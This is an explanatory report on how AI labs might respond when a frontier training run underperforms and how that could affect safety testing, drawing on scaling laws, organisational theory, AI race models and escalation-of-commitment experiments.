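# What AI labs do when a frontier training run disappoints, and what it means for safety

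## What a frontier training run is and how it can disappoint

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable when its developer makes it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on frontier models. Developers produce each model through a training run, a computation that they plan in advance and that lasts weeks or months. Sometimes the model turns out weaker than planned. The company, or "lab", then has an expensive model it may not want to sell, a team that expected a success, and rivals who have kept working. Its next decisions can affect safety because they can change how carefully it looks for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release, and how many people and computers it keeps on that work.

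### From small experiments to release

Before training a frontier model, researchers train many small ones, varying the size, the data and the settings, to find a recipe for the big one. They need to because a developer can typically afford to train a very large model only once, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out. The DeepMind team behind that paper trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), before settling the design of one 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla.

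Pretraining comes next and is usually the largest stage. The model works through a very large body of text and other data, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and training adjusts its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that follows. Post-training then turns the result into a usable product. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model its knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to write code and solve science problems, and also to be honest and harmless.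 A lab would therefore rely on post-training both to improve a weak model and to teach it good conduct.

Before releasing the model to customers, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for misconduct, such as deceiving its users. The developer's safety framework, a written policy, specifies which test results require which safeguards and which require a halt. A system card, which some developers call a model card, describes the testing and the safeguards.

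Most of the money goes on compute, the computing power that labs measure in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, put the cost of training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at around $500 million. The final run is only part of what labs spend on compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute for research and development, including experiments, cost about $5 billion in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025, though it called both numbers quite uncertain. It also expected OpenAI's next flagship to need more compute than any before it, so spending in 2026 is probably higher. Outside estimates of how long the largest runs take are usually three or four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

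### How a lab forecasts the result

Before committing that much money to a run, a lab forecasts the run's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 0.69 if the probability is one half and 2.30 if it is one tenth. The loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity, is the average of these values over every token in a test text, and a lower loss is better.

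Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the losses of their small models with one short formula, a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the final pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because real text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the added loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the added loss from the limited amount of training. The lab estimates the constants E, A, B, a and b from its small runs, then substitutes the N and D of the large run.

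*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants from 240 of the DeepMind runs, using values read off a published chart, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.817, 0.082 and 0.075, and the predicted loss is 1.97. Suppose a lab plans a run with ten times the compute. Compute grows roughly with N times D, so scaling both equally multiplies each by the square root of ten, giving about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The size penalty drops to 0.055, the data penalty to 0.049, and the predicted loss to 1.92.

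Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by 0.05. The improvement looks tiny because most of the loss is E, which no training can remove; the removable part shrinks by about a third. An improvement this small also leaves little room for error in the constants. With the original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the formula gives 1.92 for Chinchilla, so two fits to much the same runs predict losses that differ by as much as a tenfold change in compute would produce. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the mismatch partly to fitting software that had stopped too early, and the DeepMind team confirmed this.

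That mistake has been fixed, but the method is still widely used and has other weaknesses. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines how far the same runs can support different sets of constants. A frontier run is also, by design, outside the range of runs used to fit the constants. In most of the comparisons in *Skaling* (2026), the standard formula's errors were larger outside the fitted range, and several times larger far outside it.

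### How a run can hit its forecast and still disappoint

A disappointing run is one whose model is less capable than its developer planned. The term doesn't cover safety failures. Some disappointing runs miss the forecast loss because of bad data, a software fault or a poor extrapolation. Others reach the forecast loss, but the model still falls short of the planned capability.

One reason is that loss measures how well a model predicts, but customers pay for finished work. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly the same. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A lab also can't tell from a forecast of the loss which abilities the model will have. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026)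 reprints a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss. A lab that expected its model to do a programmer's job can therefore reach its target loss and find that the model can't do it.

The score a model needs to lead the field also rises while it is being trained. Epoch AI keeps an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The best score on it rose from 153 in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, to almost 159 in early March 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. A model planned in November to score 156 would have been clearly ahead of the best model at the time, but behind GPT-5.4 Pro if it was ready in March. Rivals who start later need less compute to reach the same capability, since Epoch AI estimates that the amount required falls several-fold each year. A model can also lead overall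 but trail in some areas. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the overall index but did not lead on software engineering.

A larger model also costs more to serve, meaning to run for customers, because the computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The larger model in the worked example would cost about three times as much to serve as Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla beat Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute, and was much cheaper to run. A lab that makes its model too large for its training compute, as Gopher was, can end up with a good model that few customers will pay for.

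### Where pretraining stands at the end of 2026

In late 2024, employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told reporters that their next models were falling short of expectations. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from that time, took this as a sign that scaling laws were breaking down. Later progress contradicted the talk of a general slowdown. Progress on three of the four capability measures that Epoch AI examined sped up with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which post-training has taught to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2026 pretraining sped up as well.

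The evidence on pretraining comes from OpenAI's internal loss record, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. METR has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

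For the levels themselves, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. In terms of Raschka's example, the typical probability on the right token rose from about 40% to about 47%. (These losses are for code, so they do not compare with the 1.97 above.)

There is less agreement on how to interpret the bend in the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that its shape is an artefact of measurement; Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that but grants that the test sample is small. In gw's interpretation, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then gained two years of ordinary research progress at once. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, fits that interpretation fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR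 finds that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling earlier while OpenAI's stayed rather flat. The two companies use different test data, which limits the comparison.

If gw is right, the employees may have described their own runs accurately in 2024, at least at OpenAI. The mistake was to generalise from a few runs to the whole field. OpenAI's record shows little progress in pretraining in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while its products kept improving through post-training. This is good evidence of a weak stretch in pretraining, but it doesn't show how OpenAI treated safety work in those years.

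### What a lab can do next

A lab with a disappointing model has roughly eight options, and it can combine them.

| Response | What the lab does | How it could bear on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | Keeps the name and the date | Late repairs may eat into the time for testing |
| Release under a lesser name | Saves the flagship name for a later model | A modest label may invite lighter testing |
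| Delay | Holds the model back for more work | Testers gain time, but impatience grows |
| More post-training | Adds reinforcement learning to the same pretrained model | New abilities or faults may appear after the early tests |
| Use as a teacher | Trains smaller models on its outputs | The smaller models may pick up its faults, and the public may never see a system card for the teacher |
| Cancellation | Stops the run or shelves the model | No release risk, but the next run may absorb the freed staff and chips |
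| Licensing a rival's model | Builds its products on another company's system | The lab depends on the rival's testing and safeguards |
| Reorganisation | Replaces leaders, merges or splits teams | Safety staff may lose posts, compute or influence |

More post-training has been attractive because it was cheap. Epoch AI estimates that until about September 2024, most language models received a hundred times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. New reasoning methods then let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, though it calls this a rough figure based on limited data. However, Lorica reports that Anthropic has warned that a cap on pretraining would push labs to get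 more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own problems for alignment (the effort to make a model's aims match its developer's intentions). A weak pretraining run gives labs much the same incentive.

### How the response could harm safety, and why cause is hard to prove

A disappointing run could lead to harm in three ways. First, the lab may feel pressure to release the model. It has already spent the money, and investors and customers are waiting, so it is harder to hold the model back over a worrying test result. Second, managers may move good engineers and scarce chips from safety work into rescuing the run or into the next one. Safety compute, the part of a lab's compute that goes to safety research and testing, is an obvious source of those chips. Third, the lab might weaken its testing by running fewer tests, giving outside evaluators less time, publishing a less detailed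 system card or loosening a threshold in its safety framework.

None of this has to happen. A model that falls short of its capability target may also be less dangerous, a delay gives testers more time, and a cancelled model harms no customers. The evidence on whether labs do respond badly is incomplete. Many sources document weak runs and many document cuts to safety work, but few show that the first caused the second.

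Labs also cut safety work for reasons other than a disappointing training run. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, emphasizes competition. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and outsiders had expected something called GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI would have felt that pressure even if its previous run, GPT-4.5, had been a great success. A company preparing to list its shares on a stock exchange has its own reasons to ship products and cut work that earns nothing. A new chief executive may dissolve a predecessor's safety team simply out of disagreement.

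Suppose a lab's model falls short in March, a rival releases a better one in April, and in May the lab shortens its safety tests while its bankers prepare a share sale for the autumn. Judging only by the order of events, the weak run, the rival's release and the planned share sale explain the shorter tests equally well. The causes can also be linked, since a rival's success may make an otherwise acceptable model disappointing.

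To tell whether a weak run or competition led a lab to cut safety work, one would want a document or witness giving the run as the reason, or a cut that came after the bad result and before the rival's release. A comparison with labs that faced the same competition but had no weak run would also help. Labs rarely publish even their loss curves, as Kaplan notes, and their internal targets are even harder to find. Outsiders therefore hear mostly about leaked runs, and may never learn of a lab that kept a bad result private and left its safety work alone.

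## Theories of how organisations act when results fall short

Labs publish little about their disappointing runs, so theory helps show what to look for. Management researchers have studied how firms respond to poor results since the 1960s, and they disagree about whether a firm in trouble takes more risks or sticks to what it already does. Results from mathematical models of races between AI labs also differ on whether the leading lab or the trailing one takes bigger risks. This work offers predictions that depend heavily on their assumptions, and none of it shows that a weak run led any lab to cut safety.

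### Performance feedback theory

Richard Cyert and James March set out the main theory in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), and Henrich Greve, among others, later developed it. In their account, managers aim for a result that is good enough rather than the best possible, and the aspiration level is the minimum they consider good enough. They mostly leave things alone while results stay above that level, but when results fall below it they start problemistic search, which means looking for a remedy until they find one they expect to bring results back above it.

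Luo and Shinkle (2024) list three things that shape the aspiration level: the previous aspiration level, the organisation's own past performance, and the past performance of comparable organisations. The organisation's own record gives a historical aspiration level, which researchers usually write as

A(t) = wA(t−1) + (1−w)P(t−1)

A(t) is the current aspiration level, A(t−1) is the previous one, and P(t−1) is the previous result. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and measures how slowly managers revise their aspiration level. If w is 0, the previous result becomes the new aspiration level. The social aspiration level is typically the average result of comparable firms.

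Suppose a lab scores its models on an index like Epoch AI's. Its aspiration level for its previous model was 142, and that model scored 150. With w at 0.5, its historical aspiration level is now 146. Its new model scores 152, while its rivals' models average 157. The run is a success against the lab's historical level, which it beats by 6 points, but a failure against its social level, which it misses by 5. If managers blend the two levels, they will judge the run a failure when they give the social level more than about 55% of the weight.

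The lab may also have planned for a score of 156, and it isn't obvious where a plan fits in the theory. Greve (2009), in *Model*, quotes two definitions of the aspiration level, of which only the first sounds like a plan: performance that someone "explicitly undertakes to reach", and a psychologically neutral reference point. *Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations* treats aspirations and expectations as separate variables. A loss forecast from a scaling law is an expectation in that sense. If the two are separate, a run that misses its forecast but beats the lab's past results and those of its rivals should cause little upheaval.

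The formula also implies that standards change over time. If the lab's next two models also score 152, its historical level rises to 149 and then 150.5, and the same score becomes barely adequate. If a lab's scores keep falling, its historical level will gradually fall too. Its social level will not fall while rivals improve, so a lab that compares itself mainly with them could remain below its standard for years.

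Cyert and March expected organisations to look for solutions first near the symptom and near current practice. For a lab, that probably means cleaning the data or adding post-training. If that fails, they thought the search would widen to parts of the organisation that are too weak to resist or whose contribution to the main goals is hard to calculate, such as research. Safety research at an AI lab fits this description fairly well, since the accidents it prevents are hard to count. The theory would therefore explain a lab moving staff and compute from safety to fixing the disappointing model.

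Falling short should also make managers more willing to take risks. Greve (2003), in *Investment and the behavioral theory of the firm*, combined the two ideas and tested them on the growth of production assets at Japanese shipbuilders. In his version, search can start either because results are poor or because the firm has slack, meaning money, staff or equipment beyond what current work needs. (A separate idea, escalation of commitment, is that people put more into a failing project because they have already put in so much.)

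### Threat rigidity

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, predicted something close to the opposite. They argued that when people, groups or organisations face a threat to their vital interests, they take in less information and narrow their attention. Control also moves up the hierarchy to fewer people. Together, these changes lead them to fall back on the response they know best. They based this argument on earlier research, including mid-century experiments on stress, rather than new data.

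Under the theory, a threat produces rigidity only if people notice it. Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the theory to a company that was cutting jobs, define a threat as an event or circumstance in which people perceive impending harm to their vital interests. A weak run that managers regard as an ordinary setback therefore shouldn't produce rigidity.

In a lab that does feel threatened, the chief executive would probably take over decisions that team leaders used to make, fewer people would see the test results, and engineers would return to whatever worked last time. These changes could help or harm safety. Tests that the lab has run before every release for years may well survive because they are routine. Unexpected findings are less likely to reach the people in charge, because there are fewer ways to report them. If the lab is most practised at responding to competition by shipping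 quickly, rigidity would lead it to do so again.

That flexibility is also a weakness, since one can describe almost any response as familiar after the event. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of work on the theory and found it popular but little developed, with many researchers straying from its assumptions. They asked for clarity about which threats produce rigid responses. Without that, we can't use the theory to predict how bad a training run must be before a lab responds rigidly.

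*Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations* describes a disagreement between two literatures. Researchers who study decline argue that declining organisations drop risky activities such as innovation and then decline further, while researchers who study risk argue that poor performers often take more risks, which make their later results worse.

Both groups usually use "risk" to mean commercial risk, which the paper measures as uncertainty in a firm's income. A $500 million bet on an untested model design is risky in that sense. Skipping a safety test might not be, because it can make next quarter's revenue more certain while raising the chance of an accident. A lab could therefore become more dangerous as it becomes more cautious commercially. Applying these theories to safety requires asking which business decision is the cautious one, and for a lab with an expensive model and impatient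 investors, that may be to release the model.

### Attention to survival, and the role of slack

In papers from 1987 and 1992, March and Zur Shapira proposed a way to reconcile the theories. They added another reference point, the survival point, below which the organisation ceases to exist. They argued that managers' appetite for risk depends on whether they focus on the aspiration level or the survival point.

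The lab with a score of 152, whose rivals average 157, can make a safe improvement that adds 3 points for certain, or try a new method with a 40% chance of adding 8 points and a 60% chance of losing 2. The safe option gains more on average, 3 points rather than 2. But only the new method could close the 5-point gap, so managers who care only about catching up will choose it. If investors will abandon the lab when its score falls below 151, the new method also has a 60% chance of ending the company, and managers who are thinking about survival will choose the safe option. Ross (2021) set out to test this idea on risky choices in *Aspirations or survival*, assuming that risk-taking depends both on which reference point people focus on and on their resources.

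Slack, meaning a firm's spare resources, affects how managers interpret a shortfall. In *Less Likely to Fail*, a study of factory expansion by shipbuilders, Audia and Greve argued that large resources protect managers from the threat of failure, so they see a shortfall as a gap they can repair and take more risk. Managers with few resources see the same shortfall as a threat to the firm. On this argument, an AI lab inside a very profitable company should take bigger risks after a weak run than a start-up that must raise money every year.

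Slack can both help and harm safety. It allows a lab to wait, test for longer and do research without an immediate product, but it also allows the lab to take bigger risks. A manager who urgently needs chips may also see safety compute as slack, because taking it doesn't stop this month's product from working.

A firm near failure might also want to take risks but lack the means. *Motivation and Ability* separates the motivation to take risks from the ability to take them, and proposes that, on average, the motivation rises as a shortfall grows, levels off, and then rises again. If so, troubled firms may look cautious partly because they can't afford another risk. This distinction matters for AI labs because a lab that is short of cash can't buy another frontier training run, but it can easily shorten its safety tests, which saves money.

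The law also gives a company with few assets a reason to spend less on safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists several things that distort how much care companies take, including financial distress and "judgment-proofness", which means having too few assets to pay for the harm one might cause. For example, a $100 million testing programme might remove a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $500 million. A company with $60 billion in assets, liable for all of that harm, should pay for the tests. A company with $2 billion can lose only $2 billion, so skipping the tests would save it $100 million and add only $20 million to its expected losses. March and Shapira's model predicts that this company would avoid big gambles with its remaining cash, but its limited liability still gives it a strong financial reason to gamble with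 other people's safety.

### Rasmussen's boundary of safe operation

In the theories described so far, someone makes a decision. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described in 1997 how an organisation can reach an accident without anyone choosing to gamble. He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes broke if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third.

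Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from the economic boundary, and staff look for easier ways to work, which moves it away from the workload boundary. Both pressures move work towards the boundary of safe operation. Rasmussen compared everyday variations in how people work to the random motion of particles, which drift steadily if something keeps pushing them one way. Safety campaigns counter this drift only for as long as they continue.

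People often can't see the safety boundary, because in a system with several layers of protection, weakening one usually has no visible effect while the others hold. Rasmussen thought disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl came from organisations drifting towards this boundary under cost pressure, rather than from a coincidence of independent errors. He recommended making the boundary visible and teaching people to work near it, instead of just urging them to be careful.

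At an AI lab, this might start when a model comes out weak and the post-training team begins delivering a repaired version every week. The testers, who had planned to spend two weeks on a single version, might then rerun only the tests that the latest change seems likely to affect. If nothing bad happens, the shorter list becomes the usual one, a process sociologists call normalisation of deviance. No executive would have ordered weaker testing, and the company's records would contain no decision to cut safety.

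Performance feedback theory predicts that an organisation will change its behaviour after a result falls below its target. Rasmussen's model predicts a gradual decline in safety margins, which may begin well before a disappointing run and continue after a successful one if the testers are still overworked. A disappointing run would speed up the decline.

### A race that only the winner's safety decides

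In the theories above, organisations use rivals mainly as a standard for judging their own results. In formal race models, each lab also responds to what it expects the others to do.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so cutting safety helps a team win. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams and e = 1 means a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

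When two labs with e = 0.5 know each other's capabilities, the leader can win with any safety level that the follower isn't willing to undercut. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses s = 0.4, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2 to win, for an expected payoff of about 0.2. Letting the leader win also gives the follower 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to undercut. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

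The table applies this rule to Lab A, whose run might turn out well or badly, and Lab B, whose capability stays at 0.6.

| Lab A's capability | Leader | Lead | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.7 | A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |

A mildly disappointing run that takes Lab A from 0.9 to 0.7 doubles the danger, because Lab A still leads but only just. A terrible run removes the danger altogether, because Lab B is then so far ahead that it can be perfectly safe and still win. Lab A's behaviour no longer matters, since it can't win.

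The prediction reverses if each lab knows only its own capability. With two labs and e = 0.5, a lab of capability c chooses a safety level of c/1.5, so a lab at 0.9 chooses 0.6 and a lab at 0.3 chooses 0.2. A small cut in safety raises a lab's chance of winning but does harm only if that lab wins, which a weak lab thinks is unlikely. So a lab that privately knows its run has failed has the strongest reason to cut safety.

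With μ = 1, the chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the two labs might have, is 56% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. The chance is zero if the labs don't know even their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that this ignorance was never more dangerous than knowledge, but whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on e and μ.

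These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that each lab chooses its safety level once, and that only the winner's AI can do harm. Real labs release several models a year, and a trailing lab's model can also help with a cyberattack. Without the assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm, the reassuring result in the bottom row of the table no longer holds.

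### A race in which every lab adds to the danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe can start at any lab and wipes out the future profits of all of them. Faster research ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and reaching the end earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it.

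The main result is a hurdle for slowing down. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the industry's cumulative hazard (the risk added up over the whole period) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule bound all the labs, the hurdle would be r alone, 0.25%, because no lab could gain on another and the industry would count the whole hazard instead of a third of it.

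In Gan's baseline, racing labs finish the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and labs under a common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance. Only the figures for the common rule are results. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe for racing labs is set at 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

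A lab that slows down alone achieves much less. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the share a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%.

Gan solves the model for labs that start level, but the same payoff formula also covers a lab that has slipped behind. For a lab with probability p of winning, the hurdle becomes

Nr + NκΠp(1 − p)/(B + Πp)

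where Π is the value of the prize and B is what each lab keeps even if it loses. In the baseline, the prize is worth three times B. A lab level with two rivals has p = 1/3 and the familiar hurdle of 8.3%. A lab one year behind two level rivals has a 17% chance and a hurdle of 7.0%. A lab one year ahead has a 55% chance and, again, a hurdle of 7.0%. At two years behind, the hurdle is 4.6%. The labs in the closest race are in the greatest hurry, since an extra month is most likely to matter there, and a lab that falls well behind becomes more willing to slow down.

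That depends on what the lab has apart from the prize. If the prize is worth 24 times B rather than three times, the hurdle peaks at a one-in-six chance of winning, when the lab is about a year behind. A start-up with little business beyond the race would then hurry most just after losing ground, while a lab owned by a large, profitable company might not.

Gan's model fixes safety research's share of each lab's compute, so it can't show a lab taking compute away from safety. But when Gan imposes a 25% safety share on every lab, the modelled chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs respond by putting more compute into capability research. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn let firms divide resources between speed and safety, and find that splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed.

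### When the leader can wait

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and similar preparations, rises at a constant rate g. Danger depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. They measure the danger of racing with a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, they can sustain either racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, they can sustain pacing but not a strategy of always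 racing.

When pacing does hold, the firm that is behind always develops at full speed, and the leader may stop and wait for it. This adds no danger because the follower isn't at the frontier. If the follower slowed down, waiting would become less attractive to the leader. So in this model, a lab that has just had a disappointing run should hurry. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide new models for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

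In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied states rather than firms and found more caution in the laggard. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, it doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. When the rivals are highly hostile, it may use the technology while still behind.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whose AI system can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume it is the winner's, Fudenberg and Koh assume the danger comes from the frontier, and Gan assumes every lab adds to it. Gan's assumption seems the most realistic for a rogue agent or a cyberattack, because a system doesn't have to be the best in the world to do damage. Under that assumption, a trailing lab's shortcuts matter even if the lab never catches up.

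### Who takes more risk?

The table turns each theory into a prediction about safety, such as how thoroughly a lab tests a model before release. The predictions from the management theories assume that a lab's willingness to take commercial risks extends to safety risks, which may be wrong.

| Theory or model | Who takes the most risk | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | Labs below their aspiration level | Labs cut testing as often after good results as after bad ones |
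| Threat rigidity | Nobody takes new gambles; threatened labs repeat old habits | Threatened labs try new methods and consult more widely |
| Attention to survival | The near laggard with plenty of slack | Labs close to failure cut testing most |
| Judgment-proofness | The lab close to failure | Poorer labs test as thoroughly as rich ones |
| Rasmussen's boundary | Any lab under heavy cost and workload pressure | Testing stays steady for years, then drops after one bad result |
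| Armstrong and colleagues, public capabilities | The leader with a narrow lead | Leaders keep the same safeguards as their lead shrinks |
| Armstrong and colleagues, private capabilities | The lab that knows it is weak | Labs with hidden failures test as carefully as strong labs |
| Gan, baseline | Labs level with their rivals | Labs speed up most when they are far behind |
| Fudenberg and Koh, when pacing holds | The laggard goes fastest, but only the leader's speed adds danger | Leaders never slow down for a rival, even when the danger is high |

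The clearest test would compare two labs a few months behind the leader, one with plenty of money and one close to running out. If only the richer lab shortens its safety tests, that would favour March and Shapira's theory. If only the poorer one does, that would favour the judgment-proof theory. If both keep their tests and a leader with a narrow lead cuts its own, the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model would fit best.

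Some of the other theories predict that a lab will change course at different times. A lab that reacts to its own result should change course soon after the first internal evaluations, even if no rival has released anything. A lab that responds to its position in the race should also change course when a rival does well, even if its own run met every target. In a laboratory game that imitates an AI race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' unsafe choices were more closely related to their position in the race than to the level of risk.

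## Experiments on people facing failure, missed goals and races

In an experiment, researchers can randomly choose which people fail and compare them with those who succeed, which nobody can do with AI labs. Experiments are therefore better than case histories at separating causes from coincidences, but the failures in them are small and often imaginary. None of the experiments below involved a real training run or safety team, so they can show only whether people react to failure in ways that would be dangerous in a lab.

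### Putting more money into a failing project

Barry Staw, who later helped propose the theory of threat rigidity, reported the classic experiment on escalation of commitment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 undergraduates to play a financial officer at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, would get $10 million for research and development. They then read five years of invented results, which showed their division either recovering or sinking further, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The other students learned that a different officer had made the first choice.

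Students who had made the first choice gave their division 64.8% of the new money if it was doing badly and 46.0% if it was doing well. Staw attributed this to self-justification, with students spending more to avoid admitting they had been wrong. A chief executive who reacted like this to a disappointing run would put more compute into rescuing it, and some of that compute might come from safety research.

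Staw reported that people give more money to a failing project than to a successful one, and more to a project they chose than to one they inherited. These two claims have not held up equally well since. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 online participants in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025). The table shows the average amount, out of the $20 million, that participants gave to the division that had received the first investment.

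| Who made the first choice | Division doing well | Division doing badly |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | $11.5 million | $8.4 million |
| Another officer | $9.0 million | $7.0 million |

Participants gave less to failing divisions, the opposite of Staw's finding. They favoured divisions they had chosen themselves, but about as much after good results as after bad ones.

Other attempts found less escalation. In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993; J. Scott Armstrong, not the Armstrong of the race model) gave Staw's task to 365 business students but changed the spending to advertising or product design. All the students had made the first choice themselves. Across seven comparisons, they gave an average of 54% of the new money to their original division after bad results and 55% after good ones. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021),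 translated Staw's materials into Polish and analysed the answers of another 365 people. Those participants also gave more to successful divisions, and it made no difference who had made the first choice.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, pooled decades of studies and found that personal responsibility was among the factors that increased escalation. A meta-analysis can't easily correct for unpublished experiments, so the large recent replications probably deserve more weight. They suggest that people usually cut a project's funding after bad results, but may cut it less if the project was their own idea.

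Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek also point out that Staw's students never had enough information to tell which division was the better investment. Someone who gave more to the failing one might have thought that it needed the money or that five years was too short for research to pay off. Similarly, a lab may add post-training to a weak model out of stubbornness or because that is the cheapest way to get a good product.

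### The aircraft that was 90% finished

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent most of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar couldn't detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm started selling a plane that radar also couldn't detect and that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish their own plane.

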